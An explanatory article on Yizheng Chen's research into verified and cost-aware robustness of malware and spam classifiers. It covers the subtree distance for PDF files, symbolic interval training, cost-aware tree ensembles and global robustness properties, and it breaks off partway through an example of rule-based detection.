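# Yizheng Chen's research on verified and cost-aware robustness of security classifiers

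## Evasion attacks and Chen's first verified malware detector, to 2020

Yizheng Chen is a computer scientist who builds machine-learning models to detect malware, spam and online fraud, and studies how well they work when attackers try to evade them. After a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology, she was a postdoctoral researcher at Columbia University and the University of California, Berkeley, and became an assistant professor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2023 (UMIACS, 2023). Throughout her work from about 2018 to 2021, she argues that a defender cannot make evasion impossible but can prove that whole classes of cheap evasion fail, leaving attackers with expensive ones. In the talk abstract *Verifiable Machine Learning for Security*, Chen (2022) gave as her key result that "enforcing robustness properties can increase the economic cost of evasion".

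### Classifiers, evasion and robustness

A security classifier is a model that labels files, accounts, links or websites as malicious or benign. It uses features, which are measured properties of the item, such as the number of followers an account has or whether a document contains a script. Two rates describe its performance on ordinary data: the true positive rate is the share of malicious items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign items it wrongly flags. Nearly everything a mail scanner handles is harmless, so its false positive rate has to be very low. A rate of 1% would produce ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless attachments.

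An evasion attack changes a malicious item so that the classifier labels it benign while the item still does its harm. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) note that PDF malware detectors had reached 99% accuracy with false positive rates under 0.1%, yet trivial edits still defeated them. In one case from their conference slides, adding pages from a harmless document got a malicious PDF past Gmail's scanner without changing the exploit. Detectors of this kind add up many weak signals, so enough benign-looking material can outweigh the few signals that come from the exploit.

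Much of the research on robustness developed around images, where the standard goal is norm-bounded robustness, meaning resistance to all changes within a fixed mathematical distance. The common L-infinity bound lets every feature, in this case every pixel, change by up to the same small amount in either direction, on the assumption that a person would not notice. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that this reasoning does not apply to malware because victims do not look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can make large changes as long as the program still works. The L-infinity bound is useless for features that can only be 0 or 1, because any bound below 1 permits no change and a bound of 1 permits every change.

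A researcher can check in two ways whether a classifier withstands the changes within a given bound. The first is to run known attacks and count the inputs on which they fail. This gives estimated robust accuracy, which may be too high because a better attack might succeed. The second is to prove, by analysing the model itself, that no change within the bound alters the label. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which such a proof succeeds, so any error in it is an underestimate. Statistical guarantees, like those that *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) offers for executable files, fall between the two because they hold with a stated confidence. Chen (2019), in *Verifiably Robust Machine Learning for Security*, a talk at a USENIX meeting on security and AI, described the run of new attacks and defences as a "cat-and-mouse game" and presented proof as the way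 to end it. She stressed that the analysis must be sound, meaning that if it finds no successful attack within the bound, none exists, even for an adversary who knows the defence and adapts to it.

### A distance for PDF files

Chen had already worked on proofs of this sort for images. *MixTrain* (2018), written with Shiqi Wang and others at Columbia, introduced a faster way to train image classifiers with verified robustness and reported up to 95.2% verified robust accuracy against L-infinity attackers. Malware detection needed a different bound, one that described the changes malware authors make to files.

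A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another. Following the references from the root object produces a tree, with branches for the pages, the metadata, the actions to perform on opening, and so on. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) proposed classifying PDFs by this structure, because attackers can hide and disguise JavaScript almost anywhere in a document's text. Its detector, Hidost, records a 1 for each path through the tree that the file contains and a 0 for each path it does not. Chen's data had 3,514 such paths. She and her co-authors rejected an alternative set of 202 features, many of them counts, because a single insertion can push a page count to any value. An insertion under one branch of the tree can only change a known group of zeros to ones.

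On this tree they defined the subtree distance, the number of branches directly under the root at which two files differ. The size of the difference within a branch does not matter. Changing the metadata branch affects at most 4 features and changing the pages branch up to 1,195, yet each counts as a distance of one. (Read strictly, the paper's set formula would count an altered branch twice, once in each version, but its examples count it once.)

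The insertion property at distance one requires that no insertion under any single branch makes the classifier label a malicious file benign. The deletion property at distance one requires the same of deletions. Chen and colleagues also defined broader properties that cover deletions in any two branches, insertions in all but one of the 42 branches, and insertions anywhere.

Even at distance one, the property covers far too many files to test exhaustively. An attacker who inserts material under the pages branch can include or leave out each of 1,195 paths, which gives up to 2^1,195 combinations, a 360-digit number, and there are 41 other branches to choose from. Many of the combinations correspond to broken files that would do no harm, but the classifier must label those malicious too to satisfy the property. This is acceptable as long as the false positive rate on real benign files stays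 low.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its loss, a measure of error, is small on the training files. Robust training adds a second term for the worst file that an attacker could reach. For a malicious file x with label y, a network f and a set D(x) of all the files within the property, the quantity to minimise is

L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x′)), with x′ ranging over D(x).

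The two terms are weighted equally. Computing the maximum by checking every candidate is infeasible. Adversarial training, the usual approach, runs an attack and uses the worst file it finds, which gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Chen and colleagues instead computed an upper bound with symbolic interval analysis, a technique that Wang and others had developed for checking trained networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) contrasts this technique with testing methods that search for attacks but can never show that none exist.

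The method replaces numbers with ranges. For an insertion under one branch, every path missing from that branch gets the range 0 to 1, and all other features keep their values. For a deletion, the paths present in the branch get that range. The analysis then passes the ranges through the network layer by layer to get a range for the output. Plain interval arithmetic makes the ranges too wide because it treats two appearances of the same input as independent: if x lies between 0 and 1, it places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The symbolic version keeps formulas in terms of the inputs, so such terms cancel. No single linear formula fits the network's non-linear units, which turn negative values into zero, so the analysis bounds their output between two straight lines. The final range may be wider than necessary, but it contains every possible output. If the worst end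 of that range still yields a malicious label, the network is proven to label every file in the set malicious. Training uses the same worst end to compute the second term of the loss.

One range therefore covers all 2^1,195 combinations in the pages branch. Each file needs 42 ranges for the insertion property, one per branch, so the 6,867 parseable malicious training files needed 288,414 in total. Training alternated between small batches for ordinary accuracy, for insertion and for deletion. It took 84 minutes on a desktop machine, compared with less than a minute for the same network trained without the properties.

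### What the authors proved

The files came from Contagio, a public collection, with about 13,000 for training and 6,000 for testing. Chen and colleagues trained seven verified models and compared them with twelve baselines: a plain network, five adversarially trained networks, two ensembles that classify several cut-down copies of a file and combine the answers, and four monotonic classifiers. The monotonic classifiers are tree ensembles, which sum the outputs of many decision trees. Their score never falls when feature values rise, so adding material to a file never helps the attacker. The verified robust accuracies below were measured on 3,416 malicious test files. The paper's main model, the two-property model, was trained on single insertions and single deletions. The three-property model was also trained on unlimited insertion.

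| Model | Accuracy | False positives | 1 branch deleted | 1 branch inserted | 2 branches deleted | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.25% | 0% | 49.82% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, both properties | 99.92% | 0.15% | 98.51% | 0% | 87.47% | 0% |
| Ensemble, both properties | 99.87% | 0.26% | 97.22% | 99.97% | 7.43% | 0% |
| Monotonic, 100 trees | 99.04% | 1.78% | 7.67% | 99.04% | 0% | 99.04% |
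| Two-property model | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.68% | 91.86% | 85.28% | 0% |
| Three-property model | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.03% | 99.00% | 58.58% | 88.99% |

The abstract reports 92.27% average verified robust accuracy over three properties, which is the mean of the two-property model's 99.68%, 91.86% and 85.28%. The average excludes both wide insertion properties, on which the model scores zero. The paper's conclusion also gives 99.68% and 85.28% as the insertion and deletion results, but both are deletion results.

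The 91.86% means that for about 3,138 of the 3,416 files, no insertion under any one branch can produce a benign label, whatever the attacker knows. The analysis found no proof for the other 278, but that does not mean each of them can evade detection. A gradient attack with full access to the network, under the same restriction, succeeded on only one file (0.03%).

Results for the adversarially trained network show why Chen and her colleagues did not rely on testing alone. The gradient attack put the network's robust accuracy at 84.6% against insertions in a single branch and 94.7% against insertions anywhere, while the verified figure was zero for both properties. An attacker who can insert anywhere can still use any single-branch insertion, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher in the second case, and the attack must have missed evasions that existed.

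These guarantees raised the false positive rate. The rate of 0.56% is about 15 of the 2,698 benign test files. The plain network flagged 2, and the three-property model flagged about 51. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, rebuilt Chen's classifier in a version whose accuracy and false positive rate on the Contagio files match the three-property model's. On a later collection of some 45,000 files, its accuracy fell from 99.15% to 85.15%. It still caught 97.04% of the malware, but it also flagged 25.28% of the benign files. Liu and colleagues attribute this to benign PDFs having changed faster than malicious ones. Chen's proofs concern edits to malicious files, so they do not address this failure, which would rule the classifier out for anyone running a mail scanner. The comparison did not include the two-property model, which started from a lower false positive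 rate.

### The building-block argument

A real attacker can edit more than one branch of a PDF's tree. In a short talk at a second USENIX event in August 2019, Chen (2019) argued that proven robustness to simple edits, or "building-block attacks", also "makes it harder for attackers to come up with more sophisticated attacks". Automated evasion is a search that starts from a working malicious file, makes small edits, and keeps those that bring the file closer to a benign label. In a PDF, the edits are insertions and deletions in the tree, since a replacement is one of each. If no single edit is enough, the search has to find a combination that works, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Chen and colleagues concede in their slides that "unbounded attackers can always evade the classifier". For attackers outside the bound, they could only measure how hard evasion was, not prove it.

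Five of their seven attackers did not respect the properties. The most informative of these was an evolutionary attack, which uses only the classifier's labels and scores. It mutates real files and runs them in an isolated test environment to check that they still behave maliciously. In an early version of the paper, they stopped such an attack after ten hours, when it had evaded a plain network on 185 malicious files and a robust one on 4. For the published version, they ran an improved attack for three days to two weeks per model, and it evaded the two-property model on all 495 starting files.

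The attack needed up to 43 mutations to get files past the two-property model, while two were enough to get any file past the plain network. The paper reports this as 21 times more changes. The number of features changed rose from 133 to 475, or 3.6 times. Both multiples use the plain network, the weakest baseline. Evading the ensemble trained on the same two properties took at most 7 mutations and 300 feature changes, so the two-property model's advantage over it is smaller, at about 6 times for mutations and 1.6 times for features. The hardest file required 43 mutations, but 15 were enough for 63% of the files.

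An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, needed a feature distance 10 times larger and 3.7 times more mutations to evade the two-property model than to evade the monotonic classifier of 100 trees. Each model faced an attack designed for it. Against the monotonic classifier, the attacker moved the exploit to another place in the file, and one such move was often enough. The attack on the two-property model spread insertions and deletions over many branches. Knowing the defence still helped the attacker, cutting the median number of mutations from 11 in the non-adaptive attack to 8.

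An unbounded gradient attack with full knowledge of the network reduced the two-property model to 7.38% robust accuracy and the baseline networks to below 1%. This gap means little in practice because the attack alters feature values rather than files, and its changes often break the malware. When Chen and her coauthors converted the altered features back into PDFs, an average of about 65% still fooled the thirteen neural networks they tested, but only about 6% did so and remained malicious.

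In the remaining test, the attacker placed a malicious payload inside a benign file instead of adding benign material to a malicious one. None of the proofs cover this starting point. The two-property model caught none of the 250 files made this way, while the three-property model caught 50.8% and the monotonic classifier 48.8%. The three-property model was also the only one of the three to withstand its adaptive attacker. It kept 44% robust accuracy after three weeks, though the authors say the attack had got stuck and needed improvement.

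These measurements only partly support the building-block argument, because blocking the simple edits was not enough by itself. The ensemble has higher verified accuracy than the two-property model against single insertions and only slightly lower verified accuracy against single deletions, yet it was evaded after 7 mutations. The two differ most clearly on deletions in two branches, a property neither trained on, where the ensemble has 7.43% verified accuracy and the two-property model has 85.28%. Chen and colleagues connect the longer attacks to this figure. The difficulty of evasion increased most where the resistance carried over to pairs of edits, which depends on the model and has to be checked each time.

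Counts of mutations and changed features measure the length of a computer's search rather than an attacker's effort. The subtree distance treats every branch alike, although some parts of a malicious file take no effort to change and others would take a skilled author days to rework. Chen's next project, on tree ensembles, assigned each feature its own cost.

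## Training tree ensembles against attacker costs, 2019 to 2021

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method based on the observation that an attacker's costs differ between features, and between raising and lowering the value of a single feature. For example, a spammer pays less for a new domain name than for a new server, and a malware author can remove a digital signature from a file far more easily than add one from Microsoft. The USENIX Security Symposium published the final version in August 2021.

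Chen and colleagues argue that a uniform bound on feature changes sacrifices accuracy to resist changes no attacker could feasibly make, while leaving the classifier open to easy changes larger than the bound. They illustrate this with four points and two features. A split trained with an L-infinity bound classifies 75% of the points correctly and appears to keep that accuracy under attack. However, one point can move further along the easily changed feature than the bound allows, so the true accuracy under attack is 50%. A split chosen using the real attacker costs reaches 100% with and without the attack. The example is constructed, so it proves only that such cases can exist.

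Chen and her co-authors worked on tree ensembles because security teams use them widely against malware, phishing and fraud, while most research on robustness concerned neural networks. A random forest averages the predictions of trees grown independently on random samples of the data. In gradient boosting, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

### From costs to boxes

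Before training, an expert ranks how hard each feature is to change. The paper names five factors. One is expense, such as the price of domains and servers. Another is functionality, since a website that mines cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers has to call a particular hashing function to keep mining. Suspiciousness matters because an account that sends more tweets than 99% of users risks a ban. The direction of change matters because adding useless libraries to a program is easier than removing the ones it needs. Finally, the difficulty depends on the starting sample, since an attacker who begins with a harmless file faces different work from one who begins with a malicious file.

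The expert then puts each feature, separately for increases and decreases, into one of four categories: negligible, low, medium or high cost. Each category gets a number, the share of the feature's full range by which an attacker can move it. For feature j with value x_j, the allowed interval is

[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

where l_j is the limit on decreases and h_j the limit on increases. Together the intervals form a box around each data point. In the model that the authors call M2, the limits are 12% for negligible, 6% for low, 3% for medium and 0 for high cost. An L-infinity bound is the special case in which every limit is the same.

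The case study was spam on Twitter. A spam link usually passes through a chain of redirects before it reaches a landing page with the harmful content. Chen and colleagues computed 25 features of these chains and of the accounts that posted them, for about 187,000 malicious and 236,000 benign tweets. One feature counts the domains that share a landing page's IP address. According to their conference slides, an attacker can raise this number cheaply by putting more domains on the same server, but has to buy new hosting to lower it. The number of IP addresses per landing page is instead cheap to lower and expensive to raise. The geographic distance a chain covers is expensive to reduce, because spammers use whatever compromised machines they can get, while benign chains mostly stay within one or two countries.

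An attacker can increase or decrease each of the 25 features, which gives 50 possible moves. The paper ranks 24 of them as negligible cost, 17 as low, 6 as medium and 3 as high. An attacker can therefore change most of the features in at least one direction at low or negligible cost.

The method also accepts constraints that depend on the data point, such as one that allows no changes to benign points. The Twitter experiments used only box constraints, which allow the same changes to harmless links as to spam. Training therefore also guarded against spammers changing harmless links, which they have little reason to do.

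### Choosing a split under attack

A decision tree sorts items by a series of tests such as "is feature j below η?". To choose a test, the training algorithm tries every feature and threshold η and keeps the split with the largest gain. The gain is the drop in a score that measures how mixed the labels are within each group. A common score is Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels. It is 0 for a group with one label and 0.5 for an even mix of two. After a split, the score is the average over the two groups, weighted by size.

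The box makes some points uncertain. A point to the left of the threshold can cross it if it lies within h_j, and a point to the right can cross if it lies within l_j. All points between η − h_j and η + l_j could therefore end up on either side. Robust training judges a split by its worst case:

gain under attack = s(before) − max s(after),

where s is the score and the maximum covers every way of placing the uncertain points. Each point has two possible sides, so k uncertain points give 2^k cases. Forty points give more than a trillion, and the algorithm faces this problem again for every candidate split.

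Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice of split with six points ordered along one feature, the first four of one class and the last two of the other. The natural split, between the fourth and fifth points, classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can move both of those points across it, which reduces accuracy to 66.6%. A split between the third and fourth points misclassifies the fourth, but an attacker cannot move any point across it, so accuracy is 83.3% with or without an attack.

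Gini impurity gives the same verdict. The six points together have an impurity of 0.444, and the natural split has four possible outcomes:

| Points that cross | Impurity after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.444 |
| Fourth only | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Fifth only | 0.267 | 0.178 |
| Both | 0.417 | 0.028 |

One split has a gain of 0.444 without an attack, but an attacker can reduce it to 0.028. The other has a gain of 0.222 whatever the attacker does. Ordinary training would pick the first split because its gain without an attack is higher. Robust training compares worst-case gains, so it picks the second.

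Chen and her coauthors use a greedy rule to avoid checking every case. It starts with only the points that cannot cross the split, then takes the uncertain points one at a time, computes the score with the point on each side, and leaves it on the side where the score is worse. For k uncertain points, this takes 2k calculations instead of 2^k. In the example, the fourth point goes right, where it mixes with the sixth, and the fifth then goes left, which is the true worst case. In general, the rule can miss the worst case because it never revisits a placement. Chen's PDF detector was trained against an upper bound on the attacker's success, but the greedy rule gives a lower bound, so this training does not prove robustness.

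Hongge Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, had already posed the worst-case problem for L-infinity bounds. Yizheng Chen's cost-aware paper uses their algorithm as its main comparison, under the name "Chen's method". For boosted trees, that algorithm checks only four cases: no uncertain point moves, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. Hongge Chen and his co-authors had also noted that each feature could have its own bound, so unequal limits between features were not new. The cost-aware paper added separate limits for each direction of change, a procedure for setting them from expert knowledge, and a better, greedy search for the worst case. On four datasets, the greedy search found a more damaging case than the four-case check in 88% to 99.7% of splits, and a less damaging one in at most 8.6%.

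*Treant*, by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, was the closest rival of the time and modelled costs more directly. It gives the attacker a budget and a list of rewriting rules, each with a cost. A rule specifies a feature, the values at which the rule applies, and how far the feature can shift. In their malware test, each of three rules adds a call to one system function at a cost of 20 units, so a budget of 40 allows two of them. A box has no shared budget, so an attacker inside M2's box can push all 25 features to their limits at once. Chen and colleagues write that the two threat models are equally expressive, but a separate interval for each feature cannot represent a limit on total cost.

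Treant also handles the 2^k cases exactly. Once the predictions of the two new leaves are fixed, each uncertain point goes to the leaf where its loss is larger, regardless of where the other points go. A standard solver can then find the best pair of predictions. Calzavara and colleagues also object that Hongge Chen's algorithm evaluates each split in isolation, although the attacker's best route may change as the tree grows. The same objection applies to Yizheng Chen's algorithm. Treant adds constraints that prevent later splits from giving the attacker a better route.

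In the Treant paper's tests, Treant's advantage over Hongge Chen's method depended on the data. The tests measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Under the strongest attack on census data, Treant kept an AUC of 0.89 and Hongge Chen's method 0.53. On malware data, both kept 0.97. Yizheng Chen and her co-authors objected that working through combinations of rules generally takes a lot of computation, but they did not run Treant in their own experiments.

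### Measuring the cost of evasion

Training against a box covers attackers who can change features only within set limits. To measure how much an attacker without those limits would have to change an input to evade a model, Chen and colleagues used an exact attack from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph's *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015). A tree ensemble only tests features against thresholds, so its output depends on which tests an input passes. The attack represents the result of each test by a variable that is 0 or 1. Constraints keep the results consistent (a value below 3 is also below 5), select exactly one leaf in each tree, and require the sum of the leaf values to give the wrong label. An optimisation program then finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies all the constraints.

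When the program finishes, it proves that no smaller change to that input evades the model. But Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a given label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and one evasion can take up to an hour. That is too slow to repeat throughout training, but researchers still use the attack for evaluation. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses it alongside Veritas, a quicker search tool.

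Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to harden boosted trees with a faster, approximate attack. They trained a model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s on images with up to 28 of 784 pixels altered. The attacker then had to change more pixels to fool the model, but it was easier to fool than the original when changes were measured by the total or the largest change in brightness. This supports the cost argument because making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another, so it matters which kind the defender chooses.

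For the cost-aware models, the exact attack minimises attack cost instead of distance. The cost of an evasion is

Σ w_j |x′_j − x_j|,

summed over all features, where x′ is the altered input and the weight w_j depends on the feature and on the direction of the change. The authors set the weights in inverse proportion to the box. If the box lets a low-cost feature move twice as far as a medium-cost one, each unit of change in the medium-cost feature costs twice as much.

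Yizheng Chen and coauthors first tested the splitting algorithm without any costs, using a plain L-infinity bound on four standard datasets, none of them from security. For boosted trees, the smallest change needed to evade the model was on average 2.78 times larger than under regular training and 1.25 times larger than under Hongge Chen's method. For random forests, the paper reports 3.52 and 1.7 times. The 1.7 figure does not match the paper's results, where the four ratios (1.11, 1.32, 2.07 and 1.40) average about 1.48.

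The largest of those ratios comes from a poor classifier. On ijcnn1, a dataset about misfires in a physical system, the robust forest had an AUC of 0.75. Its accuracy was 92%, but always answering "no misfire" would score 90.5%. It is hard to change the output of a model that nearly always gives the same answer, so some of the forest's robustness is probably an artefact. Without this dataset, the average advantage over Hongge Chen's method is about 1.28. Yizheng Chen and coauthors acknowledge the weak forest and take it as a reason to look beyond uniform bounds.

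### What robustness cost on Twitter

For the spam data, Yizheng Chen and colleagues trained 19 cost-aware boosted models in four families. Models in the same family use the same ratio between the cost categories but different box sizes, and each family has a matching attack cost. The team compared these models with a regular model and three models, C1 to C3, trained by Hongge Chen's method with L-infinity bounds of 3%, 5% and 10%.

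Cost 1 uses weights of 1, 2 and 4 for negligible, low and medium-cost changes and forbids high-cost ones. Cost 2 allows high-cost changes and uses weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3 for the four categories. Costs 3 and 4 forbid high-cost changes. For the other three categories, Cost 3 uses weights of 1, 1 and 2, and Cost 4 uses 1, 2 and 2. The table shows the comparison models and four of the 19. "Spam caught" is the true positive rate at a threshold that allows 1% false positives.

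| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Spam caught | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Cost 3 | Cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.38% | 0.89% | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| C1 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 81.8% | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| C2 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 79.1% | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| C3 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 69.3% | 0.156 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 96.1% | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
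| M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 79.5% | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 91.6% | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 77.5% | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

In the paper's headline result, its best model, M2, raises the attack cost on Cost 1 from 0.010 to 0.106, a factor of 10.6. M2 also raises the number of false alarms among the 71,070 benign test links from about 630 to about 2,900. At a 1% false positive rate, it misses about a fifth of the spam, while the regular model misses 0.3%.

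M2 is also a weak example of what the method can do. M1 uses a smaller box and reaches 93% of M2's Cost 1 with half the false positives. M6 reaches 98% of M2's Cost 1, exceeds M2 on the other three costs, and catches far more spam at the 1% threshold.

M6 also provides the best evidence against uniform bounds. It beats C1 on accuracy, false positives and all four attack costs, with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth. No other cost-aware model beats C1 on all of these measures, although M2 falls short only on accuracy, by 0.05 percentage points. M6 also withstands larger changes than C1 as measured by L1 and L2, two standard distances that M6 was not trained for.

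However, C2 and C3, which use the uniform bound, exceed all 19 cost-aware models on all four measures of attack cost. The calculation that gives M2 a factor of 10.6 gives 13.3 for C2 and 15.6 for C3. But few operators would accept their false positive rates of 7.27% and 11.96%, so the cost-aware method still offers a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

Allowing the attacker a larger box during training often made the model weaker. In the first family, Cost 1 rises from 0.099 for M1 to 0.106 for M2, then falls to 0.034 for M5, whose box is nearly three times as wide as M2's. In the second family, Cost 2 falls with every increase in the box. This is likely because a wide box makes so many points uncertain that hardly any split keeps a useful gain. Chen and colleagues recommend tuning the box for each application, so expert knowledge of costs sets its proportions,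 but its size has to be found by tuning.

The regular model was also smaller than the robust models, which further weakens the comparison. It had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while all the robust models had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24. Some of the tenfold difference may come from size, but it is hard to guess whether a larger regular model would have been more or less robust. Hongge Chen and colleagues found that additional trees made regular models more robust on image data and less robust on some other datasets.

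Chen and coauthors scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so an attack cost of 0.106 corresponds to moving a single negligible-cost feature by 10.6% of its range. An attacker could in principle meet the whole increase in cost with changes that the paper ranks as negligible. The factor of 10.6 therefore does not mean that spammers would have to spend 10.6 times as much money.

The weights come from the same expert ranking as the boxes. This makes the test demanding in one respect, because the attacker knows what the model was trained to resist, but it also means the test cannot expose a mistake in the ranking. If hosting servers became cheap, Cost 1 would still miss attacks that relied on buying them, because it forbids those changes. For her next project, Chen used measured account prices and moved from measuring evasion on individual test links to proving properties for every possible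 input.

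## Guarantees that hold for every input, 2021

In November 2021, at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), Chen and five co-authors presented a way to train classifiers with global robustness properties, which hold for every possible input. The proofs for her PDF detector had been local, meaning they covered only particular test files, so a defender had to hope that later malware would resemble those files.

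Security data offers little support for that hope, because malware and benign software both change and attackers can choose inputs unlike anything in a test set. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors were commonly inflated, partly because researchers ignored time when splitting training and test data. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of apps and found that its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android malware, also found that detectors weaken as malware evolves.

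A proof that covers all inputs does not depend on a sample, so it stays valid when the data changes. The classifier can still become less accurate. This happened to an early detector that had monotonicity, the simplest global property.

### Monotonicity and its price

Monotonicity, which four of the baselines for Chen's PDF detector already had, means that raising a feature never lowers the classification score F:

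F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x_j ≤ x′_j and all other features are equal.

The property suits features that attackers can raise cheaply but not lower. It is reversed for features that are cheap to lower.

To learn which changes are cheap for spammers, Chen and her co-authors studied the prices of 6,125 Twitter accounts for sale. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, and those with longer names cost $298. Long names are therefore much cheaper for spammers to get, which is a reason to require that a longer name never lowers the score. Accounts with short names may also be older or have more followers, so these averages don't isolate the effect of the name on the price.

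Incer, Theodorides and colleagues had already applied this reasoning to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). David Wagner of Berkeley co-wrote both that paper and the CCS paper. Incer and colleagues examined 13 categories of yes-or-no features to find which changes an attacker could make easily without breaking the malware. They dropped those that were easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts, and recoded others. For example, they merged the features for loading a library at start-up and loading it while the program runs, because a malware author can easily switch from the first to the second. They also recorded the absence of a trusted signature instead of its presence, so that removing a signature, which is easy, raises the feature's value.

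Incer and colleagues' monotonic detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6%. They call the difference the cost of security. They recovered most of the lost detection by flagging a program if either of two detectors did. One such pair caught 73% of the malware, including 56% of the malware that the monotonic detector caught and no easy change could hide. Microsoft credits their work in its explanation of monotonic models.

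The loss in detection performance can be much larger. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured F1 scores of 0.239 for monotonic boosted trees and 0.381 for unconstrained ones on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. Harmless features cannot lower an app's maliciousness score in a monotonic model, so a benign app that contains every feature of a piece of malware must score at least as high as the malware. Herzog and colleagues' own monotonic design reached 0.384, slightly above the unconstrained boosted trees, but the same design without the constraint reached 0.481.

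Monotonicity also did not stop Incer's detector from becoming less accurate over time. A version trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware in the next scans and 44% in scans from June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The property held throughout, so attackers still could not use easy changes to hide the malware it caught, but the detector needed retraining to catch the rest.

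### Limits on low-cost features

Attackers can easily raise or lower the values of low-cost features, so monotonicity does not help with them. Leaving these features out would often discard useful information about attackers who have not yet adapted. Under three of the other properties in the CCS paper, the classifier keeps these features but limits their influence.

Stability limits how far any one of them can move the score:

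|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c whenever x and x′ differ only in feature j.

The defender chooses the constant c. If c is small, an attacker who changes one low-cost feature can evade the classifier only if the item was already close to the boundary between malicious and benign.

The high-confidence property concerns items that the classifier considers almost certainly malicious. Writing g for the sigmoid function that turns a score into a probability, it requires that

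if g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0 whenever x and x′ differ in only one low-cost feature.

The probability may fall, but the label has to remain malicious. Redundancy extends this to groups of related low-cost features, such as several features that all depend on how often an account tweets:

if g(F(x)) ≥ 0.98, then F(x′) ≥ 0 whenever x and x′ differ only within one group.

An attacker who changes only low-cost features then has to change features from at least two groups to evade a confident detection, which should take more work than adjusting one kind of behaviour.

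The 98% threshold also avoids a difficulty with norm-bounded robustness that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson describe in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). No useful classifier can keep its label under small changes at every input, because the label has to switch somewhere and some inputs always lie right next to that boundary. Leino and colleagues give their network an extra output that means "no answer". They calculate an upper limit on how fast the network's outputs can change, and the network outputs a label only when that label's lead is too large for any change of the given size to overturn. This leaves a strip without answers between any two labels.

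A mail scanner has to deliver a message or block it, so abstaining only postpones the decision. The high-confidence property lets the classifier label every input but leaves the less certain detections unprotected. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) adapted this use of confidence to neural networks in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*.

The fifth property, small neighborhood, covers slight changes to all features at once, on the assumption that attackers can usually afford them:

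|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε whenever every feature moves by at most ε standard deviations.

This property resembles the L-infinity bound, but it measures changes in standard deviations, so the permitted change in each feature depends on that feature's normal spread. It also limits how much the score can change instead of requiring the label to stay the same, so inputs near the decision boundary do not make it impossible to satisfy. Rule-based scores jump whenever a feature crosses a threshold, and the property limits the total of several such jumps.

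### Finding and removing violations

Chen and her co-authors used a logic ensemble, a classifier made of if-then rules. Each rule adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. Training begins with an ordinary decision tree. Each path from the root to a leaf becomes a rule, with the tests along the path as its conditions and the leaf's value as the number it adds.

A simplified detector for cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers, shows how the method works. Suppose it has two features: whether a page runs WebAssembly, a format for fast compiled code, and how many web workers, or background threads, the page starts. The first tree might give these rules:

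| Conditions | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| No WebAssembly | −1.2 |
| WebAssembly and fewer than 8 workers | +0.9 |
| WebAssembly and 8 or more workers | −0.3 |

A mining page with four workers scores 0.9 and counts as malicious. If its owner starts four more workers that do nothing, the score drops to −0.3 and the page counts as benign. The drop could come from a few browser games in the training data. Idle workers are easy to add, so the defender wants the score to be monotonic in the number of workers, meaning that adding workers never lowers it.

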